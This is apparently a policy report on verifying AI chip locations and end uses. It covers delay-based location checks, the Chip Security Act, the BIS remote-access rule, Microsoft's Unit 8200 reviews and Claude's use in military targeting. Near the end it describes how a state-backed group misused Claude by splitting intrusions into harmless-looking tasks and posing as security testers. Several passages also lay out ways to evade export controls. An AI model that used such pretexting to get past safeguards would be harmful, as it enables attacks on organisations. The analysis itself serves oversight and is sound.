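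A quick answer shows that the chip is near, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away. The signal may have taken a roundabout route or waited at a busy router, or the owner may have delayed it on purpose. Regulators would have to treat slow answers as inconclusive and ask the owner for other evidence.

The method is also imprecise. A circle of 200 kilometres around Singapore includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia, and no realistic measurement of signal delay over the internet would separate Hong Kong from neighbouring Shenzhen. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concedes that signal delay is much less precise than GPS, but argues that delay is harder to falsify and precise enough for export controls, where the usual question is whether a chip is in the wrong country.

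A more serious weakness is that response times vary even when the equipment is where it should be. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) explains that each reply passes through the operator's software and network equipment and then over the internet, all of which add irregular delays. The regulator has to accept the slowest replies from compliant customers, or it will wrongly accuse some of them. If replies from an approved data centre take between 2 and 12 milliseconds, the limit has to be 12 milliseconds, and a reply within that limit could have come from up to 1,200 kilometres away.

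A smuggler with an unusually fast connection could exploit this margin to make a distant chip seem closer. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that someone who took control of a landmark server could falsify the measurements. To address these risks, they propose keeping a register that ties every chip to a site and placing many landmarks near locations where diversion is likely. Shorter distances generally mean fewer irregular delays, so the regulator can set a tighter limit.

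Rajaraman and colleagues would go further and put a 5G radio in the same package as the chip, so that the answer no longer passes through the operator's equipment. In their simulations, the timing of genuine replies varied by only 2.6 milliseconds, and the system rejected every attempt to pass off a chip 300 kilometres away as local. The design needs a private 5G cell at each site and new hardware, so it can't verify the location of chips already sold.

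### Cost and the period before installation

Delay checks on existing chips would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers. Developers have already built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100.

Three researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of delay checks with that of physical inspections. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them. Tavenner (2026) interviews one of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* The result depends on the model's assumptions, since nobody has used either method on a large scale against real smugglers. It is still plausible, because an inspector's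 costs recur with every visit, whereas a landmark server can check thousands of chips every day.

The CSET researchers also judged five kinds of method by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay checks met all four criteria. The researchers found video, inventory software and mail-in inspections not secure enough, while Avellar and Grunewald give return requests their highest rating. Both teams say visits are still needed to follow up suspicious results. A strange delay is a reason to investigate, but prosecutors will usually need someone to establish what happened to the chip.

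Delay checks begin only when the owner has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so they cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage. In the Supermicro case, the servers allegedly went to China during this period, when landmark servers would have received no signal from them.

A chip's failure to report can still be informative if the rules set a deadline for reporting. If every exported chip had to report from its declared site within, say, 90 days of delivery, Company-1 would have had to explain why thousands of them never did. Without a deadline, the regulator cannot distinguish a smuggled chip from one waiting for a building to be finished. The regulator would also need the register of chips, because it cannot notice a missing report from a chip it doesn't know about.

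Hidden trackers can show where a shipment goes for part of its journey. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report, based on two people with direct knowledge, that US authorities had secretly placed location devices in selected shipments at high risk of diversion. This method helps only with shipments already under suspicion, and a tracker in the packaging no longer shows where the server is once someone repacks the server.

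### Nvidia's software

Nvidia already sells part of what such a system would need. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, a program that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the program could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would be useful against smuggling.

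Customers could choose whether to install the program, which limited its value as evidence. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that operators control the software and can disable or remove it. Smugglers' chips would therefore send no reports, and the only evidence would be accurate reports from honest customers' chips.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for some customers. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, "neocloud" providers outside the United States, which specialise in renting out AI chips, will have to use it to verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products for BIS audits. A customer who removes the software will now be breaking a requirement, so missing reports become suspicious. But the measure covers only one class of customer, and it does not help with a server that goes missing before anyone installs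 it. The evidence also comes through a system built by the company that sold the chips.

The announcement weakened the industry's argument that tracking might be impossible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements then before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports those requirements, has since said that Nvidia's own staff reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. His recollection would be weak evidence on its own, but the company has now told customers to use a product that does much the same thing.

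### Objections about back doors and usefulness

Many buyers worry that a chip that can report its location to an American company might also carry out other remote commands. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back-door risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in American technology. If they didn't, some customers might turn to Chinese chips, which no American agency could track.

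The Center for AI Safety, which supports the requirements, replies that delay checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. The mechanism largely supports this claim, because the landmark server can determine which chip answered, when, and how far away it could be without needing to see the customer's data or programs. Infobae notes that the proposed law would only locate chips and would not allow anyone to disable them.

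This reply is convincing about the delay check itself, but less convincing about what may be added later. The design by Rajaraman and colleagues would suspend a chip's computing whenever it failed a location check. Foster has announced a bill for next year under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. A foreign buyer who installs the firmware today may reasonably wonder which functions a later law will add. Publishing the firmware would partly address this concern, because outside experts could confirm what the present version does, though they could not say what later versions will do.

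A chip's location does not show who is using it. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Location can still help detect diversion. The servers in the Supermicro case had allegedly left for another country, and a reliable location check on installed chips would have revealed their absence without any knowledge of the customer. The article also argues that tracking is not feasible at scale, but that claim has become harder to defend since Nvidia's announcement.

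### The Chip Security Act

The requirements that Foster supports are in the Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that the Senate's annual defence bill included a companion version.

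The measure was not yet law in early December 2026, but its prospects were good. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach it to the final defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Foster says that support grew after the news about Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia that is under criminal investigation in the United States.

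The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users.

How far the evidence can be trusted depends largely on which mechanism the department accepts. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several, including periodic audits at the buyer's site, certifications by an American company that it still controls the chips, and delay checks through a landmark server. Some are much harder to fake than others. A certification is another signed statement from an interested party, though under the draft only companies that keep continuous and secure control of the chips can provide one.

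In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the committee's version calls for "periodic" audits without saying they must be unannounced. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the wording supports the point. A company could satisfy the requirement with a scheduled visit, and the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly prepared for two such visits. The Commerce Department could still insist on surprise visits or attestation when it writes the detailed rules. Under the committee's text, it would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and would have to do so only "to the maximum extent practicable".

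## Finding out who uses rented computing power

A company that could not lawfully buy a chip may still be able to use one that passes every location check. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which a customer in a restricted country rents an American chip that remains lawfully in an overseas data centre. The operator assigns the customer some servers, and the customer sends its program and data and receives the results over the network.

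For several years Chinese companies appeared to be free to rent computing power abroad. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. According to National Law Review, BIS did not expressly say whether renting out a chip's computing power counted. Meanwhile, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came to be regularly cited among the top ten importers of AI chips. Import figures alone cannot separate chips that served local firms from those rented to Chinese firms or smuggled onward.

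### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to close this route. Its main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender has "knowledge" that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to or for a restricted company. Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of all the chips concerned. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

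A Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company is therefore restricted, even though the Entity List might not cover such a subsidiary. The rule also extends to the customer's own customers. Holland & Knight quotes BIS's explanation that a licence may be needed when a data centre rents to an unrestricted firm that trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's computing across several of its sites if those sites are "linked data centers". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the term covers facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

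The obligation continues after delivery, because BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a new transfer. WilmerHale notes that this applies even to operators that had no part in importing the chips, and that data centres run by American companies are not exempt. Operators that already served restricted companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence.

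Here too, a supplier that is aware of a high probability of prohibited use counts as knowing about it. According to Holland & Knight, a note to section 744.24 also requires the supplier to obtain enough information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in the restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the centre cannot or will not provide this information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes such a refusal as a warning sign, and National Law Review adds that the supplier must resolve it before going ahead.

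This improves on the end-use check because a refusal comes before the sale and can stop it. When an owner refuses an end-use check, BIS is left with an unverified rating and equipment it cannot find. But the presumption also gives a dishonest operator a reason to lie, and a list of invented customers may look sufficient until someone checks it.

Under one exemption, no licence is needed if the centre provides computing power only for a "commercial recommender system" and BIS receives a report of the arrangement. These systems rank or suggest products and content, for example in online shops and on social networks. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. Knowing the customer's name is not enough to tell whether the exemption applies, because a social media company may well run both kinds of system on the same chips.

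BIS also maintains that part of the ban dates from 2023. It says the phrase "for an entity", introduced that year, always covered chips for a data centre where a restricted company was the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50 per cent of the total computing power. On that reading, a site with 400 H100s built to rent 250 of them to a Chinese company may have broken the old rule, although it is far below the new threshold. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) says this raises questions about "bare-metal" rentals, in which one customer takes whole servers.

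Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. Those claims may also make evidence harder to get. BIS advises companies that broke the old rule to disclose it voluntarily, but the operators with the most informative records of Chinese customers now take the greatest risk by handing them over.

### New destinations and the end of an inventory scheme

The rule also requires a licence for chips and servers going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if BIS receives a monthly report. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the recipient must file the report, but WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster both say the supplier must.

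National Law Review lists the contents of these reports: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The reports are due by the first business day of the following month. BIS could add up the reported quantities to estimate how many chips an American-owned data centre in Malaysia should have, and an inspector could check that number. But the list doesn't include serial numbers or how the operator later divides the capacity among its customers.

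Holland & Knight also reports a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. BIS's summary lists only the other five countries. The two accounts may differ only in presentation, because earlier chip controls already covered a group of countries that includes the Emirates.

At the same time, BIS abolished the Data Center Validated End User scheme, the source of the inventory logs and twice-yearly reports described earlier. The bureau had created the scheme in 2024 with its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*. Approved data centres could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, the trade publication Capacity reported, they also had to accept on-site inspections and strictly control access. BIS can still write such duties into individual licences, but it has given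 up its only standing requirement for inventory logs just as it has come to depend more on operators' records.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

To calculate TPP, BIS multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Dividing 12 million by 15,824 gives about 758 chips, close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA quotes from TechCrunch.

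An older official estimate gives the same answer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that the White House equated 26.9 million TPP with roughly 1,700 advanced chips, or about 15,800 TPP per chip. The abandoned rule of January 2025 would have let a company order 26.9 million TPP without a licence, so WilmerHale calls the new threshold "notably low".

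TPP measures how fast chips can work. The amount of work they actually do also depends on how long they run and how much of their peak speed the program achieves, which engineers call utilisation:

operations = peak speed × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

A customer who runs 750 H100s for 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation, a plausible rate for training a large model, performs about 7.7 × 10^23 operations (a peak of 989 × 10^12 operations per second per chip × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds × 750 chips). That is roughly two and a half times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The same chips would need about 13 months to reach 10^25 operations, the level at which European Union law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk.

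An auditor can use such a total to rule out some uses. A customer that used 7.7 × 10^23 operations in a month did not train one of today's leading models from scratch in that time. But the total does not show what the customer was doing, because a translation model or weapons research could have used the same amount. It is also rather rough, because an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers while its TPP stays the same, and an auditor who has only the rental records must guess the utilisation.

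Since the threshold is a limit on capacity, a customer can do a great deal of computing without crossing it:

| H100s rented | Period | Aggregate TPP | Operations at 40% utilisation | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 1 year | 11.1 million | 8.7 × 10^24 | No |
| 750 | 30 days | 11.9 million | 7.7 × 10^23 | No |
| 800 | 1 day | 12.7 million | 2.7 × 10^22 | Yes |

A customer who rents 700 chips for a year gets about 320 times as much computing as one who rents 800 chips for a day, but only the one-day rental exceeds the limit. There is still a good argument for limiting capacity. A supplier has to decide before shipping whether it needs a licence, and a contract can state how many chips a customer may use, but nobody knows in advance how many operations the customer will perform.

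It is less clear whose use counts towards the 12 million. BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one passage of the preamble and for "companies" in another. If ten unrelated Chinese firms rent 100 H100s each from one data centre, their combined use is above the threshold, but each firm's own use is far below it. WilmerHale appears to count such firms together. An auditor would need to know which reading BIS will apply, because it determines whether small customers matter.

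### Auditing the computing power an operator provides

To check an operator against the threshold, an auditor has to find out who ultimately owns each customer and how many chips the customer can use. Company registers and shareholder lists help identify the owners, but a Chinese group could buy a customer the week after the check.

The operator's allocation log is the most direct evidence of access. It records which chips the operator assigned to which account and for how long. Invoices should agree with the log. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 750 chips for 30 days would cost $1.08 million, and a payment of that size would pass through a bank the operator doesn't control. If the money comes from a company other than the named customer, the auditor has reason to ask who the real customer is.

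Electricity use is a further check. An H100 server with eight chips draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 750 chips need nearly a megawatt before cooling. A meter for the whole building can show whether the log's total is believable, but it cannot identify which customer was responsible.

Suppose inspectors have confirmed that a site holds 2,000 H100s, which can supply 1,440,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. The log assigns 900,000 of these to named customers and lists the remaining 540,000 as unsold. If the electricity meter shows the whole site working near full load all month, the "unsold" chips were in use. Those 540,000 chip-hours equal 750 chips running all month, so the log may omit a customer close to the size that matters. The explanation could be innocent, such as the operator's own testing, but the operator would have to provide evidence.

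This calculation works only if the auditor knows how many chips the site holds, which is one reason to keep checking where the chips are. It will not reveal an operator that books a Chinese customer's hours under a local customer's name, because the totals will still match. It also cannot detect a customer that has access to 800 chips but leaves them idle, even though the rule concerns access.

### Ways around the customer checks

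A restricted company could stay below the threshold by renting from several providers. If it rented 700 H100s from each of five unconnected providers, it would have 3,500 chips with a combined TPP of about 55 million, but each provider could truthfully report a customer below the threshold.

This is harder for training a model than for running one. To train one large model on all 3,500 chips, the company would have to connect the sites so that they exchanged data constantly, which would slow the work and might make them count as linked data centres under the rule. Even then, the five competing providers might not realise that their customer had connected their sites. To run a finished model, the company would not need to connect the sites, because each could answer its own share of users' requests. Only someone with records from all five providers would notice that one company was using them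 all. BIS could require every provider to report its large customers, starting well below 12 million TPP, and then add up the totals for each ultimate parent company. The law firms' summaries of section 744.24 mention no such requirement.

Intermediaries can also hide who is using the chips. An Indonesian software company with entirely Indonesian owners could rent 800 chips and let a Chinese developer use them. The rule covers this arrangement, but the operator may have no way to discover it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may have to demand more information about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to it. New contracts could require customers to name anyone they pass capacity on to, and let the operator cut off those who refuse. The operator would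 still be relying on the intermediary's word unless it checked that information against payments and network connections.

BIS can sometimes act on information that operators lack. Under the rule, it can notify a company that specified items need a licence for a particular customer or destination. If an intelligence agency learned that the Indonesian company was a front, BIS could stop further shipments without waiting for evidence in the operator's paperwork. The notified company would have to take the reason largely on trust.

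Most of the evidence also comes from the operator being examined. An operator that earns a million dollars a month from a prohibited customer has a motive to edit its logs. Editing them would be harder if its systems signed each entry cryptographically and immediately sent a copy to an outside auditor. The operator would then have to falsify entries as they were made, without knowing which days the auditor would later check against bank payments and meter readings. Chip attestation could tie each entry to a real chip, but the operator would still decide which customer's name to enter. Nvidia's compulsory tracking software does not solve this problem either, because it checks chips and not customers.

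Honest customers may object to these checks too. A record of which companies rent thousands of chips, and when, would interest their competitors, and a European or Indian firm may not want the US government to have it. Collecting less information could address much of this objection. To apply the threshold, an auditor needs to know who the customer is, who owns it, how many chips it rents and when, but doesn't need to see its data or programs. The auditor could also ignore small customers and report only suspected violations to BIS. The recommender exemption is harder to check with so little information, because the auditor has to know something about a customer's programs to confirm that it runs only recommender systems.

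### Conditions set with host countries

Foreign governments have powers that BIS lacks, such as demanding records from companies on their own territory. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA, that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. These are the two totals an auditor needs to test an allocation log, and they would come from outside the American licensing system, although neither identifies a customer. Their value depends on whether Malaysia checks the figures, for instance against customs records and electricity bills, and shares the results.

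Host governments also have a reason to cooperate. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it may respond with import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower status under US export controls. The same threat could make a government reluctant to report violations it finds.

In the Gulf, the United States has attached conditions to individual approvals. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales to G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Even if a GB300 were no faster than an H100, each company's allowance would be more than 45 times the threshold in section 744.24. The conditions are strict security and reporting requirements, but the department's announcement did not set them out, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether the two companies must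 name their remote customers or only account for their chips.

G42 has its own assurance framework, the Regulated Technology Environment, for handling American chips in line with US export rules. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the group in 2024, the two companies made a binding agreement backed by assurances to the American and Emirati governments. G42 therefore has obligations that an ordinary cloud company does not, and it would risk its supply of chips by breaking them. However, G42 keeps the framework's records itself, and Microsoft, as an investor, is not an independent auditor of them. If transactions between preapproved Emirati entities need no licence, as Holland & Knight reports, BIS will also lose the chance to examine each shipment beforehand, and the conditions of approval will matter more.

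### Doubts about BIS's authority

BIS had earlier advised that such services were outside the export regulations, so it apparently thought it needed a new law to control them. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it that power. Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. The bill has not become law, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the present session ends in early January 2027.

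WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the November rule. The bureau's authority to restrict the export of a chip is clearer than its authority to require a foreign operator to obtain a licence before renting out a chip it already owns. BIS also said in its November 2026 announcement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

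An operator that expects the rule to fail in court may refuse to show BIS its customer records for chips already installed. But if the operator wants more American chips, its supplier will still have to ask about those customers, so BIS is likely to learn most about operators that are still buying.

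## Finding out what software and models are used for

An operator's records can show that a customer ran 700 chips for a month, but not whether the chips were translating news reports or intercepted phone calls. That depends on the software, which has no serial number for an inspector to match. The recipient can also copy it freely, so there is no single location to visit.

When software runs on a server, the server normally records who logged in, when, how much data they stored and which functions they used. These logs are the closest thing to an inventory, and whoever runs the server holds them.

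### What the supplier can see

A supplier can keep the software on its own machines and let customers use it over a network, as with cloud storage or a chatbot. It can also give the customer a copy to install on the customer's servers, or publish a model's weights for anyone to download.

| Form of delivery | What the supplier can see | What it cannot see | Can it stop the use? |
|---|---|---|---|
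| Service on the supplier's machines | Accounts, payments, volume of data, functions used and sometimes content | What the customer does with the results | Yes, by closing the account |
| Software on the customer's machines | The sale, requests for support and anything the software reports back | Most daily use, especially on a closed network | Partly, by withholding updates and support |
| Downloadable weights | At most, the number of downloads from its own site | Who runs or modifies the copies, and why | No |

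A supplier may not be able to see customers' content even on its own machines. Cloud companies generally promise not to look at customers' files, and customers can encrypt files so that the company cannot open them. A supplier can usually learn more from an AI service than from storage, because the model needs a readable request to answer it. The bill for a service such as facial recognition also indicates the kind of work, whereas a storage bill gives only a quantity.

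### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's attempts to find out what its Israeli military customers, including Unit 8200, were doing are unusually well documented. Unit 8200 is the military's signals intelligence agency, roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency. In January 2025 the Guardian and other outlets reported that Israel had relied on Microsoft technology during the war in Gaza. Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to investigate further.

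On 15 May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its Azure cloud or AI technologies to target or harm people in Gaza. It also found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. In the same statement, the company acknowledged selling advanced AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025).

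The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. They could learn from these what staff knew and were willing to say, or had written down, but not what was in the customer's files. Microsoft said it also could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied.

Neither of those gaps explains what the review missed. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’* reported that Unit 8200 had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, millions a day, on Microsoft's own servers since 2022. The newspaper investigated with two Israeli outlets, Local Call and +972 Magazine, using leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence. Three sources from the unit said the archive had helped officers prepare airstrikes.

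According to the leaked files, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025. The reporters equated this to about 200 million hours of audio. That is about 57 megabytes an hour, close to the rate of an ordinary music file, so they appear to have converted the storage total into hours rather than counted recordings. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* cautions that nobody can tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. The data could also include video or backups. Evidence of the archive's contents came mainly from people who had worked with it.

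Unit 8200 seems never to have declared its purpose plainly. The Guardian saw internal records of a 2021 meeting between the unit's commander and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. According to those records, the commander spoke of "sensitive workloads" and did not mention phone calls, and Nadella offered his support. Microsoft replied that Nadella had attended for only ten minutes and that nobody had discussed the content of the data.

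Some employees may have known more. The Guardian reported that, according to the documents, Microsoft engineers understood that the data would contain raw intelligence, including audio files. A source told +972 Magazine that executives at the Israeli subsidiary had received clearer hints than headquarters. Microsoft said that it had no information about the kind of data the unit stored and had never been aware of the surveillance. If the reporting is right, some employees already had relevant information in May, and the first review either did not reach them or did not get it from them.

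After publication, the Israeli military issued a broader denial than Microsoft's, saying that Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement that it supplied the defence ministry with Azure cloud services.

On 15 August Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants. The company's president, Brad Smith, gave the first results on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He wrote that Microsoft had found evidence supporting "elements" of the newspaper's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. It was the Guardian that identified this unit as Unit 8200 (The National, 2025).

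The reviewers worked from Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and never opened the customer's files. The company's records can show how much a customer stored, where, and which services it paid for, and can include employees' descriptions of the project. They are very unlikely to have confirmed that an officer used a particular call to plan an airstrike, and Microsoft has not said that they did.

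Most of these records must have existed in May. The first review may have failed because its question was broader. Reviewers looking for "harm" across a large customer's whole account would have little idea which bills mattered, but they would know where to start after reading about phone calls in a Dutch data centre. Smith said the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. The two reviews also covered different allegations. The May finding about targeting and harm could still accurately describe what the reviewers had seen, but the finding that the ministry had kept to the terms of service is hard to maintain after the September decision.

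### After the withdrawal

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, leaves the factual findings unchanged. The company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had been permissible, but the summary does not describe any reply. It announces five changes:

- stricter review before national security contracts
- closer oversight of security clearances in some countries outside the United States
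- periodic reviews of the policies on acceptable use
- more guidance for employees
- a new channel through which employees can report concerns anonymously

Three of these concern employees, which fits the reporting on what went wrong. An employee with a foreign security clearance may know what a customer is doing and be forbidden to tell headquarters. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) cites a report by the Israeli newspaper Globes that Microsoft examined whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. The subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, left after that investigation, as reportedly did several other managers. Microsoft's summary mentions none of these departures. Microsoft also chose and hired Covington, so the second review was not an independent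 audit.

Closing the accounts ended both the service and Microsoft's view of the data. Intelligence sources said the military planned to move the recordings to Amazon Web Services, according to a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon did not say whether it knew of the plan. A new supplier would not have Microsoft's emails and billing history, so an investigator tracking the recordings would have to start again.

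In November 2026 the Guardian reported on a different project at Amazon. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *Amazon’s facial recognition safeguards face questions over Israeli military surveillance*, an Israeli military department uploaded about 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians in early 2024 to use Rekognition, Amazon's facial-recognition service. The department had reportedly told Amazon that it wanted the service for a facial-recognition project. Amazon says that it has no visibility into customers' workloads. If the report is accurate, however, Amazon knew the department's declared purpose and which service it was using, even without viewing the photographs.

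IBTimes UK's *Israeli Military Uploaded 3.5 Million Photos of Palestinians to Amazon* points out that the leaked documents do not establish that Rekognition determined any particular detention. The documents also do not show what accuracy the military required of a match, or prove a breach of Amazon's rules. Amazon's current AI policy, which bans unlawful tracking and identification, dates from January 2025, after the upload.

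Amazon might also have trouble acting on a breach, which would give it less reason to investigate its customers. Its Israeli government contract, Project Nimbus, reportedly prevents it from cutting off state customers on its own initiative, even for uses that conflict with its standard terms, though Biometric Update adds that exceptions may apply.

The digital-rights group EFF argues that cloud companies should check for human rights risks in advance, because by the time a leak reveals a problem, the harm has happened. The Microsoft case supports this, since the archive had reportedly been running for about three years before the newspapers described it. But advance checks depend on what the customer discloses, and Unit 8200 reportedly disclosed very little.

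### Claude in the Maven system

Anthropic has faced a similar problem with a domestic customer, the American military, which has used Anthropic's model Claude. The case shows how little a supplier may learn about how its model is used once it is running inside a customer's system.

Manson and Chang report in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school* that US Central Command has used Claude in the 2026 war on Iran. Claude is one of several AI tools in the Maven Smart System, a platform that helps staff generate "points of interest" and make decisions faster. The command says it struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by 6 April.

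On the first day, 28 February, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. In an interview published in June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. "We don't have access to, we don't know exactly how these models were used," he said. At the time, the Pentagon was investigating the strike and had not publicly accepted responsibility.

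Amodei also said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, and that he thought the military had followed the principle that a human makes the final decision. Given what he said about access, he cannot be basing either claim on Anthropic's own observation. The company may know what its contract required and what the military told it, but it could not use either to confirm what happened in Minab.

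Complete logs could show whether Claude had processed information about the school and whether an officer had approved the strike, but not how carefully the officer had checked. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. That figure alone does not prove haste, since many officers can work at once and may have prepared targets long before. But Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, warns that human approval could become a "rubber stamp" as targeting speeds up.

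Any such logs would probably be on military networks. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it could not manipulate Claude once the military had deployed it in classified networks (Associated Press, *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*, 2026). The company had an interest in saying this because it was contesting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. A court ruled in its favour in August (Deutscher, *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models*, 2026). A company that cannot change a model might still be able to see how it is used, but a closed network's lack of an outside connection would prevent both. An outside investigator would need the Pentagon's records to establish what Claude did.

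### Usage monitoring and regional restrictions

A provider that runs a model on its own servers is in a better position because it can scan requests automatically for signs of prohibited use, have staff examine suspicious accounts, and close them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had caught a group using Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations. Anthropic judged the group to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had divided the work into harmless-looking tasks and posed as security testers, and a few break-ins had succeeded before Anthropic stopped it.

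Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so if it identified the group correctly, the group got past the regional restriction and Anthropic's monitoring detected it late. Such restrictions usually rely on internet addresses, phone numbers and payment details, which show only where a customer appears to be. A user in Shanghai can connect through a server in Tokyo or buy access from a reseller, and the provider's records will then show a Japanese connection or the reseller's account. A log with no Chinese addresses is therefore weak evidence that no one in China used the service.

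Location is also poor evidence of ownership. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies more than half owned by firms from excluded regions, wherever those companies operate. The provider has to trace shareholders to apply such a rule, as a data centre operator does under the American rule on remote access.

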